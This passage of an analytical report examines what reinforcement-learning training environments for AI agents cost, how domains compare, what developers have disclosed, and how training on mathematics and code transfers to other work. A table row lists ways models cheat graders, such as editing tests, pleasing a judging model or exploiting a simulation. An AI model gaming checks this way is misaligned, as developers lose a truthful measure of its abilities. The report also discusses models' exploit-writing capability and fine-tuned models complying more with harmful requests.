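At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 6% (1 minus 0.999 to the 64th power), and the model would need about 1,290 attempts to reach 73%.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what the attempts cost. The three work at Mechanize, and their article ends with a recruitment notice for people to build environments. They expected that within a year an average attempt would use 500,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), five times as many as in August 2025. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged for the output of its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

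500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

Laboratories use a task in several training runs, and five uses bring the total cost to $2,400. At the same $7.50 per attempt, the 1,290 attempts at the harder task would cost about $9,700 in one run.

Erdil and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on computing for a task that cost $100 to make. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Five months later, the usual range interviewees reported was still $200 to $2,000 per task.

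The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* gives 16 attempts per task for full-scale training on coding. That cuts the cost to $120 per run, or $600 over five runs. The $15 was also a retail price. If a laboratory's own cost is a third of that, the $600 becomes $200. A developer with these costs could reasonably buy much cheaper tasks than Mechanize recommends.

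A good task also doesn't necessarily need expensive human labour. After building their 45,320 environments, Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and filtering the results, which left about 9,000 good environments. Including construction, the total comes to about $163 per environment kept, below the interviewees' range. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on a standard bug-fixing benchmark after training on this material, compared with 50.2% after training on tasks from SWE-rebench. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.0% and 63.4%. Part of the difference may come from quantity, since Fu and colleagues started with more than twice as many tasks.

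They also used older open models, which they trained to imitate successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. They kept attempts only from tasks that a stronger model solved once or twice in four tries. A task with a 2% pass rate would fail all four tries 92% of the time, so this filter removes most of the hard tasks that a leading laboratory wants. To tell a very hard task from an impossible one, the laboratory has to pay for many more attempts, or for a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer.

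### Pricing a spreadsheet environment

Suppose a laboratory wants an imitation spreadsheet program and 500 tasks for it. The lowest plausible cost estimate uses the price of an ordinary website copy and the lowest price per task. The highest uses the price of the Slack-like replica and the top of the usual price range per task.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $300,000 |
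| 500 tasks | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Total per task | $240 | $2,600 |

The tasks make up about 80% of the total cost in both versions. If the laboratory ordered only 20 tasks, the software would make up most of the cost, and the total cost per task would rise to $1,200 in the cheap version and $17,000 in the expensive one. A popular application is therefore a better investment than an obscure one that is equally hard to copy.

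These figures are rough. Nobody in the interviews quoted a price for a spreadsheet program, and a developer who started from an open-source one could avoid much of the cost in the first row. If the quoted prices are for shared environments, exclusive rights could raise the cost of the expensive version to $6.5 million. Under Mechanize's assumptions, the computing for 500 tasks would cost another $1.2 million.

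A leading laboratory can easily afford any of these totals. If it has no good spreadsheet environment, it more likely had other priorities or couldn't find enough good tasks.

### Five domains compared

The entries below are judgements based on the factors above, since nobody has measured most of them.

| | Competition mathematics | Repository bug-fixing | Office software | Legal drafting | Running a business for a year |
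|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking success | Answer key | Automatic tests | Inspection of the final file or record | Rubric and judging model | Profit, which depends partly on luck |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes | A year, unless simulated |
| Resetting | Nothing to reset | New container | Restore the copy's data | Reload the documents | Only in a simulation |
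| Fidelity | Complete | High, since the code is real | Depends on the copy | Good for documents, poor for clients and courts | Poor, since customers and rivals react |
| Experts | Many problems already exist | Programmers have done most of the work | Office workers and engineers | Lawyers, for every task | Few, each with a handful of cases |
| Main way to cheat | Guessing or finding the answer | Editing tests, finding the later fix | Satisfying the check but damaging other data | Pleasing the judge | Exploiting the simulation |
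| Finding a useful pass rate | Easy, with problems at every level | Filter a large supply | Adjust the number of steps | Partial credit helps | Hard without splitting up the goal |

Legal drafting costs little to run because the documents are plain text, a reset takes no time, and a model can write a contract in minutes. Grading the contract is expensive and accounts for almost all of the cost, and experienced lawyers may disagree about whether it is good. Some parts of the job are much easier to check, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a contract uses its defined terms consistently. If a laboratory builds tasks for those parts first, its model could learn to cite only real cases but still give away too much in a negotiation.

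Success for the business is easy to define as a year's profit, but that takes a year to measure and depends partly on luck. Erdil and colleagues expect future tasks to include running mock online shops. A simulation can compress the year into hours, but someone has to program the customers, and a model that learns to exploit them may fail with real ones. Rewarding each month's profit would give faster feedback, but it would also favour a manager who cuts maintenance in January, even if that causes breakdowns the following year.

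### The order in which developers built

Before training agents in these domains, developers used reinforcement learning on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with less emphasis on tools. Barber and Denain date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers next built copies of websites and applications for agents that use a browser. By January 2026, interviewees expected the fastest growth in business workflows, such as expense reports and customer records, and in longer tasks that cross several applications. Kourabi and Patel add that demand was still greatest for coding, but that spending had increased in photography, music and design.

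Cost explains much of this order. Mathematics needs no software, coding can use real programs and existing tests, and office work needs copies of applications but often leaves a result that a program can check. Value also explains some of it, because coding is a huge market and the laboratories employ many programmers who can tell a good coding task from a bad one. Cost alone doesn't explain the positions of photography and music, which are no easier to grade than legal drafting.

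Building environments in one domain also makes later ones in that domain cheaper. Once a laboratory has a copy of Slack, a browser and a code editor, it can combine them into a task where a colleague asks for a change halfway through the job. The next office task then costs less than the first legal one, even if both would have cost the same to build from scratch. A small initial preference for one domain can therefore grow into a large difference in how many environments each domain has.

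Mathematics is the cheapest domain to turn into a training environment, but one founder says its benefits carry over less well to other abilities. The simplicity of contest problems may explain both. A contest problem is cheap because it is a complete question with one answer and nothing to operate. An office agent has to find missing information, notice that a click did nothing and avoid damaging other people's files, and contest problems give no practice at any of this. Long chains of careful reasoning might still help with office work, and the founder is not a neutral source because they sell other kinds of environment.

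Another interviewee thought spending on mathematics might be shrinking. This could be because training on mathematics transfers poorly, or because models may already solve most of the problems laboratories have.

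## Case histories: domains that improved with and without dedicated environments

If the choice of training environments explains what agents are good at, models should improve at a kind of work soon after developers build environments for it, and not much before. Checking this requires knowing when developers built the environments for each domain and when models improved at it. Test scores are dated, but developers build most environments in private. The best public record comes from the few developers who describe their training in detail, usually because they also give the model away.

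### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights, gave exact task counts in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). These are the tasks on which it trained the model to act as an agent:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Questions that a model wrote about obscure subjects |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | 29% | Bug reports and fixes from GitHub |
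| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Existing problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | Tasks, tools and data that a model put together |

The general tasks run in 1,827 small environments. In one of them, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, and the price of the second night's hotel determines the budget for that day's meals. Finding a good plan is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan meets the requirements. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

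Search has twice as many tasks as code repair, even though the industry talks mostly about code. A search task, which is a question with a short answer, takes much less work to produce than a code repair task, which needs a running copy of someone's software. The counts also don't show how much training time each kind of task received.

DeepSeek also took the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks, the smallest group, which made up 5% of the total. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, including one in which the model handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. An earlier model, which had reinforcement learning only on search and code, the two largest groups, showed no such improvement. The two models may differ in other ways, but this is still good evidence that it matters which environments a developer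 builds.

It is also evidence of transfer, since DeepSeek says that training included none of the environments or tools from those tests. Practice at planning trips and solving similar puzzles carried over to dealing with a phone company's customers. The finished model scored 96.2% on the phone company's cases, 81.1% on the shop's and 63.8% on the airline's. DeepSeek trained on none of the three, so the 32-point spread can't come from building an environment for one and not another.

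NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models show how one developer's list of training domains grew. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from December, names domains including mathematics, science, competitive programming, software engineering, search and general tool use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, reports 21 environments and 37 datasets, with new environments for formal proofs and command-line work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from June, lists "office and productivity workflows". This is roughly the order that Barber and Denain's interviewees described, with mathematics and code first and office work later.

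In October, NVIDIA added a finance environment to train the abilities measured by the Vals.ai Finance Agent benchmark, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The model practises with the same tools for searching company filings that it later uses in the evaluation. Karpathy suspected laboratories of this kind of benchmark-targeted training, and NVIDIA openly describes it as ordinary engineering. A better score on that benchmark could mean better financial reasoning or just familiarity with the tools.

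Academic papers are a poor substitute for such disclosures. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, evaluated 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 milestone environments, from simple balancing problems to simulated robots to software for language agents. They trace a shift in what researchers study. But an environment affects only the models trained in it, and we can't learn from a published paper which laboratories used the environment, or when.

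### Chess

Karpathy says that extra data made GPT-4 better at chess than GPT-3.5, and there is an unusual amount of outside evidence on this claim. The online notes *Jagged Intelligence* quote the general lesson he draws from it: "We are slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

In December 2023, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. Someone evidently chose the games deliberately.

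The improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is less clear than the anecdote suggests. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from the supposedly weaker generation. A tester had it play 150 games against a chess engine and 30 against GPT-4. The tester estimated its Elo rating at about 1800, well above GPT-4's, and found that 99.7% of its moves were legal. It may have learned from the same games as GPT-4.

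Other companies' models make a better comparison. They learn from much the same web, which is full of chess, yet as late as November 2024 hobbyists had found no model from outside OpenAI that played well. At an exhibition in August 2025, leading reasoning models were still making illegal moves and simple blunders. Chess programs stronger than any human can grade every move with little computation, so checkability can't be the obstacle. When researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically on chess in 2025, it outplayed an open model from OpenAI about 17 times its size.

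Chess is easy to check, but most developers neglected it and models played it badly. A small model improved once someone trained it for the game. Environment selection predicts this pattern, but checkability alone does not. However, OpenAI's decision about chess concerned pretraining text, not environments.

### Office software and professional documents

Computer use looks like a case where dedicated environments helped, since developers bought hundreds of website copies and agents got better at office work. But Astra, which received targeted training for professional environments, also improved at research-level mathematics, so something more general contributed too. OpenAI keeps the dates of its environment training private, so outsiders can't check whether office scores rose when the website copies arrived.

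Paper Instruments, a company, came closer to running an experiment when it trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model scored higher than the original on all six knowledge-work benchmarks the company tried, by 4.1 points on average, while using 6.5% fewer tokens. On the company's own test suite, the new model beats Claude Fable 5 and costs $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5.

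No program can check a due-diligence memo, so most of the work went into the grading. A judging model marks each attempt against a list of yes-or-no criteria. One task is to write an update to a company's board that separates what the board can approve now from what still needs a lawyer's clearance. A criterion requiring the exact phrase "sole forecast basis" would fail correct answers worded differently, while one requiring only "a useful forecast update" would pass answers that never mention the lawyer. The actual criterion names the two things the answer must keep separate and accepts any wording.

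Paper Instruments used models to generate all its tasks, rejecting real users' requests as too incomplete and expert-written tasks as too expensive.

The pretraining text was the same before and after, so it can't explain the gain. The result also weakens the idea that models must stay weak at hard-to-check work, because better criteria made part of that work checkable. But 4.1 points is a modest gain from training directly on these domains. A comparison with the same amount of extra training on code would help show whether the choice of domains produced it. And if the benchmarks use judging models similar to those used in training, some of the improvement may be skill at scoring well with such models.

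### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The most famous case on the other side is Claude Mythos Preview, which became very good at breaking into software, apparently without anyone teaching it to. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and withheld it from general release, largely because of this ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had a success rate of 83% on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 67%. The difference was larger for exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different bugs, while Opus could use only one.

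The blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers as saying that they had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos's cybersecurity abilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, restates this more strongly, saying that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all.

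Anthropic said only that it did not set out to teach the model hacking, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing in the training could have taught it. The weaker claim could be true even if the model had trained on tens of thousands of bug fixes, some of which must have closed security holes. Not everyone believes even that claim. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the week of the announcement, suggests that the jump came from explicit and serious reinforcement learning on hacking.

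If Anthropic is right, the transfer would be large but between closely related skills, because someone who can find and repair the place where a program mishandles memory already knows much of what an attacker needs. That would refute the idea that each skill needs its own environment, but it would not show that training on code helps with contract law.

Evidence from outside Anthropic fits general improvement somewhat better than a sudden change in what the company trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking since 2023, found that Mythos Preview was a step up, but that models were already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a real advance in writing exploits, and mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking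 benchmarks. Improved coding ability in both companies' models would explain the similar results, but so would both companies deciding to build hacking environments.

Anthropic attributes the model's overall jump in capability to "specific human research advances". Only Anthropic knows whether these were better ways of learning from existing tasks, which would count against the bottleneck claim, or better ways of making tasks, which would support it.

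### Diagnosis with an off-the-shelf model

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study comparing an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist doctors on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system got 83% right, while the doctors got 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On cases from emergency admissions, the system got 80% right and the doctors got 47%. 박 also cites TechCrunch's objection that real hospitals would give cases this hard to specialists or a team.

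MAI-DxO is a scaffold that Microsoft built around an off-the-shelf model without changing the model's weights. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version, in which Microsoft prompted the model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely conditions, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", another model that holds the full case file.

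| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The scaffold saved a lot of money but added only 1.3 to 6.9 points to o3's accuracy, while replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29.3 points. The newer version seems similar, since Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that its results depend heavily on the underlying model.

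OpenAI's o3 was much better at medicine than its GPT-4o. o3 belongs to the line of reasoning models that began with o1, which OpenAI trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers. If o3 was trained similarly, the reasoning it learned from math and code carried over to medicine, a very different domain.

But OpenAI may have trained o3 on medicine too. It had physicians write grading rubrics for a health benchmark, and such rubrics can just as easily be used to grade attempts during training. Models can also learn medicine from its enormous literature during pretraining. Some models' training data may even have included the published solutions to these cases, although Nori and colleagues guarded against this by holding back the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the training data ended. The study shows that a company can get excellent diagnoses without building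 an environment for diagnosis itself, but it can't rule out that someone upstream, such as OpenAI, had already built one.

The benchmark would make a good training environment because it has a fixed starting point, a limited set of actions and a judging model that scores the final answer. Microsoft plans to give researchers the evaluation code. Once a lab trains on cases in this format, higher diagnostic scores will no longer be examples of improvement without a dedicated environment.

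### From contest problems to open ones

In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

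djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Developers had plenty of environments for contest mathematics, but open problems have no known answers to grade against. Either models learned to work on open problems by training on problems with known answers, or developers found a way to train them on research mathematics directly.

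Laboratories could check proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line. With it, a laboratory can reward a correct proof of any statement without knowing a proof in advance, and the check is fast and almost indisputable. NVIDIA's environment for formal proofs shows that at least one developer trains on this kind of task. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* mentions a formal-proof project that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Epoch AI sells access to programs that check proposed solutions to unsolved problems.

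Lean accounts for only part of the October results, though. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, so the model had written most of its results as ordinary mathematical prose. Each result also used about three hours of normal ChatGPT Pro computing, far too little for a method that generates huge numbers of bad proofs and uses a checker to find the good one.

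The kinds of results AI produces also suggest that it doesn't depend on easy checks. The easiest way to settle many conjectures is to find a counterexample, a single object that breaks the rule, and a program can often check one in seconds. If AI depended on easy checks, most of its results would probably be counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

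All of this concerns how models work after training. A model that writes its proofs in English could still have practised on Lean. AI can also now translate ordinary proofs into Lean, a change Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column covered in November 2026, so developers can use Lean's checker to reward proofs written in prose.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that a dedicated grader helps models write proofs. A version of V3.2 with a larger reasoning budget reached gold-medal level in two programming contests "without targeted training". For olympiad proofs, DeepSeek added techniques from a separate project on models that verify their own mathematical reasoning, and the model scored 35 out of 42. Proof checking can be an important training environment even without Lean.

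Still, an open problem is useless for training until the model can solve it, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. Laboratories must have trained mostly on theorems within reach, and the models then went well beyond them. That is impressive generalization to harder problems, but by Liu and colleagues' definitions it is in-domain, because all of it is mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of work. Astra, for example, solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but still fails most of AutomationBench.

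### What secret training data hides

Most of these cases can't be settled without a list of training tasks that only the developer has. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. That description fits a mix with many hacking exercises as well as one with none.

This weakens the cases against environment selection more than the cases for it. One disclosed environment is enough to show that a developer trained on finance, but showing that it didn't train on hacking or medicine would require searching the whole collection, including tasks under other labels, such as a coding exercise that involves closing a security hole. Even the developer may not have done this. And a phrase like "without targeted training" can mean that the model saw nothing similar, or only that nobody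 prepared it for one particular contest.

The cases in favour have a different weakness. A new model usually differs from the last one in its pretraining data, size, training methods and environments all at once, so a score that rises after a company builds environments may have risen for another reason. Companies also choose what to announce. A company that built environments for a profession and saw no improvement has little reason to say so, so the known cases probably make environments look more reliable than they are. Companies may also understate the role of environments. Anthropic, for example, had an obvious reason to present hacking as a side effect, because admitting that it had taught hacking would have been awkward.

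Laboratories could answer much of this question without giving away their data by publishing a domain's scores from two otherwise identical training runs, one with that domain's environments and one without, much as DeepSeek did for tool use. Until they do, researchers who want to know how training in one domain affects another have to train an open model on tasks they choose themselves.

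## Controlled experiments: what training on mathematics and code does elsewhere

Academic researchers can train an open model on mathematics alone and retest it on other tasks. These experiments use small models and short questions, which the models answer in a single response without tools.

### Same problems, different results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step and a reward for a correct final answer. The researchers gave both models 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

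| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
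| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of these changes were smaller than one point. Qwen gained 12 points on average across the four mathematics tests and 3.4 across the other 14. Without CoQA, that second average falls to 0.5. These averages are crude because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, but they suggest that the gains mostly stayed in mathematics.

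Two differences between the models complicate the comparison. Gemma gained only 2.2 points on the mathematics tests, so there was little improvement that could transfer to other tasks. It had also already learned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen started as a raw pretrained model. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore come from learning to give an answer and stop. That would explain why its score on CoQA, which rewards short answers that match the expected words, more than quadrupled after training on mathematics.

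Some of the losses look like changes in behavior rather than lost ability. In one tool-use question, the model has to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made one correct request. Afterwards it made the same request, but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated itself, and the grader marked it wrong. It could still make the request, but a user would have received worse help.

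A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data. As one would expect, it scored higher on CodeContests, at 30.2% compared with 23.6% for mathematics alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, rose even more, to 46.2% from 33.1%. Each mixture was run only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. If the mathematics gain holds up, developers can improve a model's mathematics by building coding environments, and a strong score in a domain is weaker evidence that anyone trained the model on that domain.

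Cheng, Huang and colleagues also checked how predictable the gains were. They fitted two simple curves to the scores from the first 200 training steps, one rising steadily with the logarithm of computing time and one levelling off, then continued training to step 350 and compared the forecasts with the actual scores. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were erratic for coding and planning. So a company that needs a certain score in law would have a reason to train on law directly, even if training on mathematics usually helps.

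### How the 2025 findings have held up

The mathematics problems came from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had reported much better transfer. In that study, training the same Qwen model on mathematics raised its score from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Scores rose even on tests that need little reasoning, from 69.2% to 70.0% on instruction following and from 35.7% to 40.7% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on problems from the same source, the last two scores each fell by more than six points.

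Part of the disagreement comes from how the models were tested. In the 2025 study, Huan and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen at 10.7% on the planning test and the trained one at 65.4%. In the 2026 study, the same untrained model scored 54.3% and the trained one 66.1%. The trained models scored about the same in both studies, so most of the 55-point gain in the 2025 study probably came from a test setup that made the untrained model fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

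The same problem affects newer work. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. On one of the twelve, MMLU-Pro, its score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would have done about as well as the model did before this training. On two tests where the model had started at 35 to 40, it gained 0.1 and 3.5 points.

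*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested which domains benefit from training in others. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in other domains. Performance in the other three, and on harder mathematics and code tests, improved mainly with training in the same domain. The researchers suspect that pretraining text explains which domains respond easily, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

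In a zebra puzzle, the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. A 7B model that the group trained on all six domains scored 39.4% on these puzzles. Two other groups' models, trained from the same base but mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0% and 0.6%. The low scores can't be explained by the puzzles being hard to check or impossible to learn, because a program can check answers instantly and the first model learned to solve many of them. Environment selection predicts this gap, although the puzzles are artificial and the first model had practised on puzzles of exactly this kind.

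The choice of problems within a domain matters too. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on mainly the harder problems in a mathematics set, it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after training on the unfiltered set. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test. A developer who chose problems only to improve mathematics contest scores could therefore make a model worse at simple programming.

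*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured five reasoning skills separately in models trained on mathematics: calculating, listing all the cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. Reinforcement learning left the five skills fairly balanced. Training on worked solutions made them uneven. One 4B model became about three times as good as its base model at spotting errors but worse at listing cases and simulating. Neither method helped much on tasks that need little reasoning. The 14B models were the ones that Huan and colleagues had released, so the results for those models are a closer look at the earlier experiment, not a replication. If the pattern is real, two laboratories with identical tasks could still produce models with different strengths and weaknesses because they trained them differently.

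### Why imitation tends to erase more

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, often harms other capabilities more than reinforcement learning does. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general capabilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both their models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen reached 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning, but it got worse on 10 of 14 outside tests, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Some of the damage may be superficial. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing would do better, probably because they stopped answering in the required form.

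Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of p × log(p / q)

Here p is an answer's probability before training and q its probability afterwards. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, the model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model might end at 74% A, 25% B and 1% wrong, a divergence of 0.43. If a teacher's solutions always use B, supervised fine-tuning might leave the model at 1% A, 98% B and 1% wrong. That model is also right 99% of the time, but its divergence is 2.74.

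This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. Researchers don't fully understand why a shift on the new task predicts worse performance on old ones.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills. The protection came from training the model on its own current attempts. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference copy mostly made no difference. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

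Shenfeld and colleagues constructed ideal demonstrations for the image classifier, as close as possible to what it already did, and fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. Qwen's losses on tool use and instruction following also came from reinforcement learning. Distance isn't the whole explanation either, according to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

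Later work also found that some comparisons were unfair to supervised fine-tuning. Hou and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually uses eight attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one solution. When they matched the total number of attempts at about 138,000, including wrong ones, supervised fine-tuning generalized as well as reinforcement learning, and a mixture of sources did better.

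In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute weak transfer to short training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions, and after one pass they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Weaker models gained little or got worse. The trained models also complied with harmful requests more often.

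The same group also compared fine-tuning on mathematics with fine-tuning on code, which comes close to measuring the strength of transfer. Coding solutions raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 66.9%, and mathematics solutions produced 60% of that gain. On AIME 2024, coding solutions produced 89% of the gain from mathematics solutions. Even solutions to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, raised the LiveCodeBench score to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues think the transfer comes from learning procedures, such as checking a step or going back after a mistake.

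With transfer this strong, neglecting either mathematics or code would leave only a modest gap between them. But the demonstrations came from stronger models, and the two sets may differ in quality. Long, careful derivations also help in both domains, so the result is little evidence of how much training on either would help with a contract negotiation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

When a score rises, the model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. Researchers tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

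Consider a test with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training more than quadrupled the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve problem 2, which it sometimes solved before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on contest mathematics and tested it on held-out problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also read solutions to the hardest problems and found that the base model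 had usually produced at least one sound argument. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but doesn't enable it to reach new ones. This is plausible, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

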